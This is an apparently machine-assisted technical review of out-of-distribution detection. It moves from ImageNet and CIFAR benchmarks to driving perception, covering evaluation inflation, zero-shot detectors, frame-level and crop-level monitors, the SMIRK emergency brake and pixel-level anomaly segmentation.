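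A normal image should be close to one class and far from the others, so its smallest distance should be low and its distances should vary widely. Suppose an image has squared distances of 2, 10 and 12 to three classes. Their variance is 18.7, or 9.3 times the smallest distance. If the squared distances are instead 8, 10 and 12, the variance is 2.7, a third of the smallest distance, so VarRatio gives the image a much lower score.

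MahaVar combines the same two quantities but needs a constant to weight them. Lee and Kang found that the best constant on one foreign dataset was ten times larger for one ResNet-50 network than for another that differed only in its training. VarRatio has no such constant, and it beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks.

The table shows average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six types of network trained on CIFAR-100. The foreign datasets come from OpenOOD v1.5, with minor changes for CIFAR-100. The "13 summary scores" include the smallest class distance and the energy score. "Whitened" features are rescaled so that ordinary distance between them equals Mahalanobis distance.

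| What the developer fits | ImageNet-1K, within / hold-out | CIFAR-100, within / hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 / 89.13 | 80.84 / 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 / 89.39 | 82.28 / 80.75 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 92.09 / 90.15 | 85.23 / 80.42 |
| Linear fit on whitened features | 98.91 / 91.65 | 94.51 / 74.70 |
| Small network on whitened features | 99.08 / 91.41 | 94.21 / 74.54 |

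The linear fit on whitened features appears to nearly solve the ImageNet-1K task under the within protocol. Its score drops by more than seven points under the hold-out protocol but stays 2.5 points above VarRatio's, so fitting on the other foreign datasets did help. On CIFAR-100, its score drops by almost 20 points and ends up 6 points below VarRatio's, so a developer would have done better there using no foreign images.

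The gap is larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet-1K, the linear fit on whitened features accepted 5.0% of foreign images under the within protocol and 35.3% under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, the share accepted rose from 26.2% to 79.8%, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio.

Inflation depended more on the information given to the fit than on its number of parameters. When Lee and Kang replaced the linear fit on the 13 summary scores with increasingly large networks, up to about 540,000 parameters, inflation on ImageNet-1K rose only from 1.94 to 3.55 points. A linear fit on an image's distances to all classes inflated AUROC by 8.33 points on ImageNet-1K and 16.83 on CIFAR-100. Sorting each image's distances by size first reduced inflation to 3.11 and 6.83 points.

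Sorting keeps every distance but removes the information about which class each one belongs to. Without sorting, the fit could rely on, for example, the fact that images from one foreign dataset tend to lie near the class "honeycomb". That would help to recognise more images from the same dataset but would be little help with an image of a deer.

The paper's title is slightly stronger than this evidence supports. A large gap shows that what the detector learned in fitting doesn't transfer to another dataset, but it doesn't show whether the detector learned a camera's compression or the real appearance of the foreign objects. A detector that has learned what deer look like is useful on a road with deer, even if it fails on kangaroos.

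### A length and an angle

For linear fits, a short formula accounts for most of the inflation. Let Δ_t be the displacement from the average normal feature vector to the average feature vector of the target dataset t, and let θ_t be the angle between Δ_t and the average displacement of the other foreign datasets. Lengths and angles both use the Mahalanobis geometry. The gap in separation between the two protocols is

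gap = ‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

Under the within protocol, the best linear score points towards the target dataset and separates it from the normal data by the full length ‖Δ_t‖. Under the hold-out protocol, the score points towards the average of the other datasets, so it separates the target from the normal data by only ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t, the part of the displacement in that direction. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a separation of d standard deviations gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

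Suppose that the features of normal road users centre on (0, 0) and those of deer on (2, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction for both. A developer who has pictures of deer can use the horizontal direction as the score, which gives a separation of 2 and an AUROC of 92.1%. Another developer has only pictures of fallen cargo. The result for deer then depends on where the cargo lies:

| Centre of the fallen cargo | cos θ | Separation of deer | Gap | AUROC for deer |
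|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 92.1% |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 80.2% |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50.0% |

In all three cases, the cargo is as far from the normal data as the deer are, so a test on cargo would give 92.1% each time. If the cargo lay on the opposite side, at (−2, 0), the detector would do worse on deer than random guessing.

Lee and Kang compared the formula's predictions with 274 measured gaps on the ImageNet networks and found a rank correlation of 0.973. Inputs that don't identify the nearby class, such as sorted distances, had an average cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.42 for inputs that do. At equal length, the predicted gap is therefore more than six times as large for inputs that identify the class.

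The angle can affect inflation more than the length does. The 13 summary scores had an average displacement of 1.61, about three times the 0.55 for 13 random directions through the whitened features. Yet the summary scores had less inflation because their cosine was 0.89, compared with 0.40 for the random directions.

Lee and Kang point out that the formula needs only the images used for fitting, so a developer can estimate inflation without running the hold-out protocol. Computing Δ_t still requires images from the target dataset. A developer can therefore use the formula to identify an inflated benchmark result, but not to predict how a detector will perform on an object that nobody has photographed.

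### One constant, and the limits of the study

Lee and Kang found almost no inflation when they tuned a single constant the usual way, on the one dataset that the benchmark designates for validation. For a MahaVar-style score, the gap was −0.02 points on ImageNet-1K and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Tuning the same constant on each target dataset in turn produced the larger gaps in the table, 0.52 and 1.53 points.

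This supports the way many papers choose a single setting, with two reservations. The designated datasets, OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet, are also among the test datasets, so the tuning and test data aren't fully separate. Tuning also achieved very little under the hold-out protocol, where the tuned score was 0.28 points better than VarRatio on ImageNet-1K and 0.11 points worse on CIFAR-100.

The study tests linear fits and one kind of small network on two benchmarks. Other ways of fitting a detector might lose less. The formula assumes a linear score and the same covariance for normal and foreign data, so it applies to the network only by analogy. Even for linear fits, the measured gap ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the predicted gap.

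The number of foreign datasets also matters. The fit on unsorted class distances had an inflation of 13.65 points on ImageNet-1K when it could use only one other foreign dataset, and 8.33 points when it could use four. Inflation was still falling, so a much larger and more varied collection might reduce it further. More than half of the foreign ImageNet images came from SSB-hard, which is heavily contaminated, so the hold-out results might be somewhat better with cleaner data. Lee and Kang confirmed that sorting kept its advantage when each foreign dataset had equal weight.

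### Changing the normal dataset

A developer who moves a detector from an ImageNet benchmark to a car also changes what counts as normal. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of change in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* by testing seven zero-shot detectors on 17 normal datasets. Zero-shot detectors use a vision-language model instead of a classifier trained for the task.

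The table gives FPR95 for four detectors. MCM applies softmax to the similarities between the image and the class names, while the largest-logit detector uses the highest similarity directly. The Mahalanobis detector also fits features of unlabelled normal images. NegLabel adds about 10,000 names from outside the set of classes, taken from WordNet, a large database of English words.

| Normal dataset | MCM | Largest logit | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
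|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 23% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 0% | 38% |

NegLabel is the best of the four on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector fails almost completely on ImageNet-1K but makes virtually no errors on satellite images.

De la Jara and colleagues explain much of this by distinguishing two properties of the similarities ℓ_c between an image and the class names:

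level = max_c ℓ_c

sharpness = max_c ℓ_c − mean_c ℓ_c

If the best similarity is 0.30 and the average is 0.20, the level is 0.30 and the sharpness is 0.10. The largest logit is the level, but MCM does not depend on the level, and neither did the softmax share in the deer example.

Sharpness works well on ImageNet-1K, where a normal photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 class names much better than the rest. Even normal satellite images match no class name sharply, so MCM accepts almost all foreign images. On the bird photographs, level separates normal from foreign images almost perfectly, but MCM discards it. The largest logit also did progressively worse relative to MCM as the subset of ImageNet classes grew. A driving system with ten or twenty classes may therefore need a different score from the one that works best on ImageNet-1K.

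NegLabel's performance depends on whether its extra words describe the out-of-distribution images. For each task, about 90% of the words it chose overlapped with its choices for ImageNet. With these words, its FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38.4 points higher on handwritten digits.

Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one normal dataset. Some of these failures occurred because the test was imprecise. Many of the 17 datasets share a pool of foreign images from the ImageNet benchmark, and the group did not remove classes that overlap with the normal ones. But five of the seven detectors also exceeded 80% on ImageNet-1K or CIFAR-100, which were tested with the foreign datasets that OpenOOD prescribes.

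The ranking of detectors also depended on the model. The researchers compared five detectors on three vision-language models, using 13 normal datasets or groups of datasets. In seven of these 13 cases, the best detector changed with the model.

One proposed remedy is to accept an image only if its original score, its level and its sharpness are all typical of normal images. This needs no foreign data, and it reduced MCM's average FPR95 in the main tests from 42.6% to 30.5%. But in a wider comparison of three detectors on nine models, it made 55 of 135 results worse, one of them by 16 points. Combining scores makes a detector less dependent on one kind of evidence, but the combined detector must still be tested again when the task or the model changes.

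### What this means for detectors built from normal samples

A detector built only from normal samples has no inflation in Lee and Kang's sense, because both protocols produce the same detector. Its test score still depends on which foreign dataset the developer chooses. Lee and Kang's AUROC results for a single ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K show how much the score varies.

| Foreign dataset | Largest softmax share | Mahalanobis++ | VarRatio |
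|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.1% | 65.1% | 70.3% |
| NINCO | 79.9% | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| iNaturalist | 88.4% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 84.9% | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Textures | 80.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

VarRatio's AUROC ranges from 70% to 99% depending on the OOD dataset, even though the network, the score and the normal images stay the same. It averages 77% on the two near-OOD datasets and 96% on the three far ones. A developer who tested only on SSB-hard would choose the softmax share, while one who tested only on Textures would choose VarRatio or Mahalanobis++.

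A developer who tries 20 detectors on Textures and reports the best result has also used foreign data to choose the detector, even though none of the detectors trained on it. The bias is probably much smaller than for a linear fit on features, but it can be addressed as in OD-test, by choosing the detector on some foreign datasets and reporting its results on others. Shafaei and colleagues also describe a version of OD-test for detectors that use no foreign data, even to set their threshold, but they did not test any detector with it.

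De la Jara's group recommends reporting the worst result as well as the average, and repeating the tests whenever the normal data or the model changes. An ordinary update to a car could change both. If engineers add deer to the known classes and retrain the network, deer are no longer OOD, and the detector that was best at flagging kangaroos before the update may not be the best afterwards.

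## Cropped road users and whole camera frames

Cropping each road user out of the camera image turns driving perception into ordinary image classification, so the detectors described so far can run on the crops with few changes. Nitsch and colleagues tried this on crops from KITTI and nuScenes. They wanted a detector that could be trained without collecting out-of-distribution images and that would add no computing time in the car, where hardware is limited and results are needed quickly.

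### Training against generated images

Their method trains a GAN alongside the classifier, as Lee's group had done with much smaller images. The generator G turns a vector n of 100 random numbers into an image the size of a crop. The discriminator D estimates whether an image is a real crop, and the classifier C predicts the type of road user. For each batch of real crops x with labels y, training updates the three networks in turn to reduce these losses:

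discriminator loss = BCE(D(x), 1) + BCE(D(G(n)), 0)

generator loss = BCE(D(G(n)), 1) + KL(C(G(n)) ‖ u)

classifier loss = CE(C(x), y) + KL(C(G(n)) ‖ u)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is small when the discriminator's output is close to the target, which is 1 for "real" and 0 for "generated". CE is the usual classification loss. The KL term measures how far the classifier's softmax shares p lie from u, which gives each of the K classes the same share:

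KL(p ‖ u) = Σₖ pₖ log(K pₖ)

With four classes, the KL is 0 when each class gets 25% and 1.39 when one class gets 100%. For the deer that the classifier labelled "car" with 93% confidence, it would be 1.08. The generator therefore learns to make images that pass as real crops but that the classifier scores about equally across the four classes, and the classifier learns to keep scoring them that way.

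On driving crops this training became unstable, and Nitsch's group had to redesign both the generator and the discriminator.

### Comparing logits with their class average

After training, the method computes the mean and covariance of the logits for each class of training crop. For a new crop, softmax picks the most likely class, and the detector compares the crop's logits with that class's mean. Nitsch and colleagues tried two scores, cosine similarity and a probability computed from the squared Mahalanobis distance. The probability comes from a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per logit. The KITTI network has four logits, so if they were normally distributed within each class, 95% of in-distribution crops would have a squared distance below about 9.5.

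To see how cosine similarity differs from softmax, suppose that cars have average logits of 10 for car, 1 for truck, −2 for cyclist and −3 for pedestrian.

| Input | Logits | Largest softmax share | Cosine similarity to the average car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 8, 1, −2, −2 | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Deer | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 93.0% | 0.74 |
| Deer, all logits doubled | 12, 6, 4, 2 | 99.7% | 0.74 |

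Doubling the logits raises the deer's softmax confidence almost to a car's but doesn't change its cosine similarity. Large logits alone therefore can't make a foreign object pass the cosine test.

### Results on KITTI and nuScenes

The KITTI crops show cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. The nuScenes crops cover ten classes, including buses, trailers, traffic cones and barriers. The whole ImageNet test set served as OOD data for both. The table also includes Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 100 times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much its outputs vary.

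| Training | Score | KITTI, AUPR-in / AUPR-out | nuScenes, AUPR-in / AUPR-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax share | 62.14 / 86.42 | 64.52 / 81.67 |
| Ordinary | Monte Carlo dropout | 54.67 / 82.51 | 55.11 / 78.87 |
| Ordinary | Chi-square | 76.12 / 65.20 | 65.92 / 64.40 |
| Ordinary | Cosine | 81.34 / 80.08 | 88.82 / 82.84 |
| With GAN | Softmax share | 78.95 / 94.67 | 74.97 / 90.64 |
| With GAN | Monte Carlo dropout | 60.47 / 90.56 | 56.88 / 82.12 |
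| With GAN | Chi-square | 76.40 / 60.71 | 66.97 / 63.74 |
| With GAN | Cosine | 89.86 / 90.25 | 91.51 / 87.90 |

With GAN training, cosine similarity has the best AUPR-in on both datasets, and the softmax share has the best AUPR-out. Nitsch and colleagues treat AUPR-in as the central measure and conclude that their method beats the state of the art. A developer who cares more about whether flagged objects are foreign would look at AUPR-out and might prefer softmax.

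The GAN's contribution depends on the dataset. On nuScenes, replacing softmax with cosine similarity raises AUPR-in from 64.52% to 88.82%, and adding the GAN then raises it by less than three points. On KITTI, the GAN adds more than eight points to the cosine detector's AUPR-in and ten to its AUPR-out, but lowers the classifier's accuracy from 94.09% to 93.30%.

The group left out Lee et al.'s Mahalanobis detector because its original version needs out-of-distribution data during development, although Hsu et al. had published a version without that requirement in the same year. "State of the art" here therefore means softmax and Monte Carlo dropout.

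### A detection accuracy that appears three times

Nitsch and colleagues also report detection accuracy, but their printed formula seems to contain an extra subtraction. They define the "minimum error probability" as one minus the smallest error, and detection accuracy as one minus that, so a perfect detector would have a detection accuracy of 0%. They probably computed their results with the usual formula, because the cosine detector has both the best AUPR-in and the highest detection accuracy (89.61%) on KITTI.

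Three other detectors in the KITTI experiment have a detection accuracy of exactly 84.61%, although their AUPR-in ranges from 54.67% to 78.95%. This is probably because the formula weights errors by the size of each dataset. If ImageNet supplied 84.61% of the test images, a detector that flagged every image would be right that often, and these three may have had no better threshold. The group doesn't give the sizes of its test sets, so this is an inference. ImageNet's usual test set has 100,000 images, which would imply about 18,200 KITTI crops.

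The nuScenes results fit this explanation, since five of the eight detection accuracies lie between 83.76% and 83.85%. One KITTI result does not fit, because the softmax share with ordinary training has a detection accuracy of 51.98%, which should be impossible if flagging everything gives 84.61%. Either the 51.98% figure is wrong or the group computed it differently.

If the inference is right, the cosine detector's 89.61% is less impressive than it looks, because the detector makes only about a third fewer errors than flagging every image would. Random guessing would reach an AUPR-out of about 85% on KITTI but an AUPR-in of only 15%. By comparison, the cosine detector's AUPR-out of 90.25% would be modest and its AUPR-in of 89.86% excellent, while the chi-square detector's AUPR-out would be worse than guessing.

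### Cars among the foreign images

ImageNet contains photographs of cars, and Nitsch and colleagues did not remove them because the test set has no public labels. They consider the overlap small and note that it is the same for every detector. They also suggest that the overlap explains the cosine detector's lower AUPR-out.

A rough calculation makes that explanation doubtful. Suppose 3% of the foreign images show known road users, the dataset sizes are as inferred above, and a detector separates everything else perfectly but mixes these images evenly among the KITTI crops. Its AUPR-out would still be about 99.8%, but its AUPR-in would fall to about 86%. Overlap of this size should therefore reduce AUPR-in far more than AUPR-out, but the cosine detector's AUPR-in is almost 11 points above the softmax share's, and its AUPR-out is more than four points below. Overlap may still contribute, but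 it probably isn't the main cause.

A more serious problem is that ImageNet photographs differ from driving crops in more than class. KITTI's crops come from cameras on one station wagon, driven in and around one city. Many distant road users cover few pixels and become blurry when enlarged to 192 by 256. ImageNet's photographs come from many cameras, and most photographers framed their subject deliberately. A detector could separate the two sets largely by sharpness, framing or background. Hsu's group had found such an effect with drawings.

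The results show that the cosine detector can tell driving crops from ImageNet photographs, but not how well it would detect a new kind of road user filmed by the same car. Holding out one class as OOD, such as KITTI's cyclists, would test this because the camera and the cropping would stay the same.

Nitsch's group shows three pictures of road users from outside nuScenes. Both the softmax and cosine detectors accept an unfamiliar car and flag a beer bike, a pedal-powered vehicle for groups of drinkers. Only the cosine detector flags a horse-drawn carriage from Vienna, which the network misclassifies as a car with high confidence. A self-driving car needs to detect objects like these, but three chosen pictures aren't enough to estimate an error rate. Also, although the detectors were trained without foreign data, their thresholds were set using the comparison with ImageNet.

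### One score for a whole frame

An object can be cropped only after something has found it. A monitor that scores the whole camera frame does not need this step and can check the input before any other perception network uses it.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) tested such a monitor, which they call a supervisor, in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*. They trained a variational autoencoder on about 8,000 simulated frames of a motorway in sunshine. This type of autoencoder also estimates a lower bound on how probable each image is, and they treated a frame with a lower bound as more anomalous. The foreign data consisted of 787 test frames with fog added and 488 frames of city streets.

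AUROC was 100% on both. The fog result is encouraging because the findings of Nalisnick's group suggested that a density model might assign foggy frames a higher probability than clear ones, but this autoencoder assigned them a lower probability. Adding fog to the same frames keeps the road, traffic and camera unchanged, so the detector can only have responded to the fog. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) similarly adds rendered rain and fog to normal driving sequences from a virtual world.

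AUROC was perfect for both foggy and city frames, but the scores of foggy frames lay much farther from those of normal frames. The simulator may have made both tasks easy, since sunny frames from a single type of road look much alike. Henriksson and colleagues defined further tests with night and rain in real driving video but reported no results for them.

The same work includes a harder test on small photographs, with CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny ImageNet as OOD. The softmax share of a classifier with 91.9% accuracy had an AUROC of 85.7%. The group also measured risk, the error rate on accepted images, and coverage, the share of images accepted, counting every accepted OOD image as an error. Half of the images were OOD, so a perfect detector could have kept the 91.9% accuracy by rejecting only that half, but the softmax detector had to reject 77% of all images to reach it.

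Autoencoders are probably not the best choice for monitoring frames. On simulated and real driving images with altered weather or adversarial changes (small changes designed to mislead a network), detectors based on feature distances have given steadier results than those based on reconstruction, such as autoencoders. But weather and adversarial changes usually affect most of the frame, so this ranking may not hold when the only anomaly is a single foreign object.

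### How a small object disappears in the average

A frame score usually averages over the whole image. If a foreign object covers a share a of the frame and has an average reconstruction error e_object, while the rest has an average error e_rest, the frame's error is

e_frame = (1 − a) e_rest + a e_object

An unfamiliar object of 20 by 50 pixels covers 0.28% of a frame of 752 by 480 pixels. If the usual error is 0.002 and the object's error is ten times as high, the object raises the frame's error by only 2.5%, to 0.00205. If the errors of ordinary frames follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0002, or 10% of the usual error, the AUROC for frames with this object is about 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fog that increases the error everywhere by half would raise the frame's error to 0.003 and be detected almost perfectly.

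| Input to the autoencoder | Normal error | Error with the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame, small foreign object | 0.002 | 0.00205 | 2.5% |
| Whole frame, fog | 0.002 | 0.003 | 50% |
| Crop half filled by the same object | 0.002 | 0.011 | 450% |

Feature vectors can have the same problem, because many image networks average their features over all positions before the last layer. Even when a frame's score rises enough to trigger a warning, it doesn't show where the object is.

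### An emergency brake that moved from frames to crops

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, ran into this problem while building SMIRK, an emergency brake for a driving simulator. It brakes for pedestrians on country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian or object in view. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the input resembles the training data, and rules check whether the result is physically plausible. The car brakes only if both checks pass.

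In SMIRK, flagging an input therefore stops the car from braking, which is the opposite of its effect in most earlier examples. The developers chose this because the driver can still brake for a pedestrian that the system misses, but cannot counteract sudden braking for a harmless object.

The autoencoder first received the entire camera image. It gave promising results for fog and nightfall but could not reject simple shapes on the road, because they were "dwarfed by the background information". The group then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object. Stretching the contents of the detection box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best.

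For the tests, eight simulated people and five geometric shapes crossed or moved along the road. The developers divided them as follows:

| Dataset | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Independent verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

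The autoencoder's threshold is a mean squared error of 0.004. The developers chose it so that the number of rejected validation images roughly matched the number of outliers among them. The threshold therefore depends on examples of outliers.

In the verification data, the pedestrian detector alone produced 330 false positives within 80 metres in 158,066 images, exceeding the developers' limit of one per thousand images. The autoencoder reduced these to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid. The remaining false positives were mainly distant children. Braking for them would have been correct, but their boxes didn't match their true outlines well enough to count as correct detections.

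The autoencoder also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number missed within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, or about nine new misses for every false positive it removed. All 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them (92%) involved the construction worker. Every person in the verification data was new to the autoencoder, but it rejected only 13 additional images of the woman in business clothes. The worker's clothing may have looked less like the training data. A detector that flags unfamiliar appearance can therefore make a car less safe if the car responds to a flag by not braking.

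Borg and colleagues still conclude that SMIRK met its requirements, because it missed 3.2% of cases within 50 metres, below the limit of 7%. The share of five-frame sequences with two or more misses rose from 0.13% without the autoencoder to 2.3% with it. This is within the 3% limit used in the results table but exceeds the 1% limit in the written requirement.

The full system braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with a shape. These are good results for a demonstrator, but the conditions were unusually simple. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenery hardly varied, and a cube resembles a pedestrian far less than a deer or a road sign might.

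The developers switched the autoencoder off within 10 metres because it could not reliably separate cylinders from pedestrians at that range, which they attribute to having few close-up training images. At longer distances, once SMIRK has rejected an object, it treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the scenario. This is workable with one object in view, but a single mistaken rejection could make the system ignore a pedestrian until the last 10 metres.

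### Retraining the network under the detector

When car manufacturers update a perception network, a detector that uses the network's outputs changes too. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) studied this by testing two detectors after every tenth pass through the training data. They had automated driving in mind but used small photographs, again with CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny ImageNet as OOD.

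One detector used the softmax probability. The other, OpenMax, measures how far a network's outputs lie from the average for each class and adds an "unknown" class to the softmax probabilities. The group trained two types of network in three ways, and the table gives the results at each network's most accurate point.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
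| VGG16 | Plain | 86.1% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| VGG16 | With altered images | 91.2% | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| VGG16 | With altered images and a changing learning rate | 92.0% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| DenseNet | Plain | 89.8% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| DenseNet | With altered images | 93.1% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| DenseNet | With altered images and a changing learning rate | 94.6% | 87.5% | 86.0% |

More accurate networks generally had better detectors, and Henriksson and colleagues describe the relation as almost linear. VGG16 was an exception, as the softmax detector's AUROC fell three points with the network's last gain in accuracy. The group attributes such losses to overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely and becomes overconfident on others.

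AUROC can improve even as the worst mistakes become more common. With a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of normal images, the softmax detector accepted 0.15% of foreign images when it used the least accurate DenseNet and 0.49% when it used the most accurate. (Two column headings in the published table appear to be swapped, and these figures assume so.) This threshold is too strict for driving, but the figures show that the more accurate network was extremely confident about more foreign images.

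The group chose OpenMax's settings with about 1,000 trial runs on one version of a network and then used them for all the other versions, which may explain some of the variation. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023), a thesis that covers both sets of supervisor experiments and SMIRK, concludes that methods developed on small images do not always transfer to realistic driving tasks and often need significant tuning. A developer would have to repeat that tuning for every new version of the network.

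## Unknown objects found pixel by pixel

When each pixel gets its own score, a small deer isn't lost in an average over the whole frame, and it doesn't have to be located and cropped before the detector can score it. A semantic segmentation network already computes logits for each pixel, so a developer can use each pixel's softmax share or largest logit as its score and get a map of scores.

### What changes when every pixel has a score

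In a cross-dataset test, every image takes its label from its dataset. Pixels need a different method because a photograph of a deer on a road contains both known and unknown pixels. Someone has to outline the deer and decide how to treat pixels that aren't clearly known or unknown. Benchmarks usually mark these as "void" and ignore them.

Unknown pixels are also rare. In the road-obstacle images that Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) collected for *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, obstacles cover about 0.12% of the pixels. AUROC doesn't reflect this rarity. Suppose a detector ranks every unknown pixel as more suspicious than 95% of the known pixels and less suspicious than the other 5%. Its AUROC is 0.95, but at that 0.12% share, a threshold low enough to flag every unknown pixel would also flag so many known ones that only about 2% of the flagged pixels would be unknown.

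| | Equal numbers | One foreign pixel in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign pixels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Known pixels | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Known pixels ranked above all foreign ones | 50 | 49,950 |
| AUROC | 95% | 95% |
| Average precision | 85% | 1% |

Segmentation papers often call AUPR-out average precision (AP). In the last column, a threshold low enough to catch all 1,000 foreign pixels also flags 49,950 known ones, so only 2% of the flagged pixels are foreign.

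Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) report a real case in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. With motorcycles, bicycles and trains as the unknown objects, the largest logit had an AUROC of 92.6% but an AP of 5.4%. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) rejects ROC-based measures for this reason and uses AP and FPR95. In segmentation, OOD is normally the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of known pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD pixels. FPR95 is 5% in both columns of the example.

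Pixels at the border between two known objects often look suspicious because the network splits its prediction between the two classes. Suppose a pixel between a car and the road has logits of 6, 6, 1 and 1, and a pixel on a deer, an unknown object, has 3, 1, 0 and 0. The largest softmax probability is 50% at the border and 81% on the deer, so a softmax detector would flag the border first. The largest logit is 6 at the border and 3 on the deer, so a detector that uses it would correctly flag the deer first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this split between classes explains why the largest logit raised fewer false alarms at borders in their tests.

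Neighbouring pixels are not independent. The 327 obstacle images contain roughly 800,000 obstacle pixels, but only 388 obstacles. If a detector found 80% of the obstacles, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, whereas treating the pixels as independent would give 0.04 points. Even 2 points is probably too low, because the 388 obstacles include only 31 different objects.

Large objects also dominate a count of pixels. If one cow covers 100,000 pixels and nine pieces of debris cover 500 each, a detector that finds only the cow catches 96% of the foreign pixels but one object in ten. Chan's group therefore also scores connected regions, called components. For a true object k, let P be all the predicted regions that touch it, and A the pixels of the other true objects:

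sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

The object counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if the share of its pixels that lie on true objects is τ or less. With TP objects found, FN objects missed and FP false alarms, the benchmark computes

F1(τ) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and averages it over several values of τ. Before counting regions, it has to turn the scores into flagged and unflagged pixels. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, criticise the benchmark for choosing this score threshold with the test labels, which a car maker would not have. They also point out that it discards predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, which may include correctly detected debris.

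### Moving image detectors to pixels

In *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) tested whether detectors that work on whole images also work on individual pixels. They adapted four image detectors and added three measures of uncertainty. They trained the segmentation networks PSPNet and DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes.

The softmax share needed no adaptation, but other detectors did. The Mahalanobis detector computed a separate class mean for every position in the image, and the group had to cut its features from 512 numbers to 32 to fit them in memory. Even then, it was too large to run on DeepLabv3+. The "confidence" detector needed an extra output branch that learns to estimate how reliable each prediction is.

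The OOD pixels came from two datasets, SUN and the India Driving Dataset (IDD). SUN contains many indoor and outdoor scenes. The group counted its pixels as OOD if their label had no counterpart in Cityscapes, and left out ambiguous labels such as "wall". IDD has the Cityscapes classes plus auto-rickshaws. Its buildings and roads look so different from German ones that even known classes scored as more likely to be OOD, so the group compared only cars with auto-rickshaws.

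| Test | Order from worst to best |
|---|---|
| Whole images, in earlier papers | Softmax share, ODIN, Mahalanobis |
| SUN pixels, PSPNet | Softmax share, ODIN, Mahalanobis |
| IDD pixels, PSPNet | Mahalanobis, softmax share, ODIN |

The Mahalanobis detector went from best to worst of the three when the foreign pixels belonged to auto-rickshaws. The confidence detector does better than the softmax share on whole images, but with PSPNet it did worse on pixels, apparently because it had mostly learned to highlight borders between classes. Mutual information, a score based on dropout, was among the worst scores on PSPNet but the best on DeepLabv3+ with IDD.

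All the detectors with an image-level counterpart did worse on pixels. Their published image results were about 0.95 or higher. Angus and colleagues plot the pixel results as bars without printing the values, but describe them as much less than 1. The networks and datasets also changed, so the drop can't be attributed solely to the move from images to pixels. ODIN was the most consistent detector, but it had an advantage because the group chose its temperature using OOD images.

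Scoring each pixel produces errors that would hardly affect a score for the whole image, such as suspicious scores for shadows and distant objects. A flooded road passed as ordinary road, and both networks classified an auto-rickshaw as a car with the same confidence as real cars. Filtering out the borders improved the results by only about 0.001.

The Mahalanobis detector also changes rank in later results. The survey *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) lists the detector's FPR95 on SegmentMeIfYouCan as 13.1% for road obstacles, better than the softmax share's 16.6%, but 87.0% for unknown objects anywhere in the scene, worse than the softmax share's 72.0%.

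*Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink, 2020) gets around the border problem by scoring each predicted segment as a whole. A small network trained on in-distribution data uses 75 measures of a segment's shape and uncertainty to predict how well the segment matches a real object. On about 2,100 images from A2D2, segments with a poor predicted match covered 77.3% of the large tractors, a class that Cityscapes lacks. Most of the missed tractors were largely hidden behind other vehicles or stood in a field.

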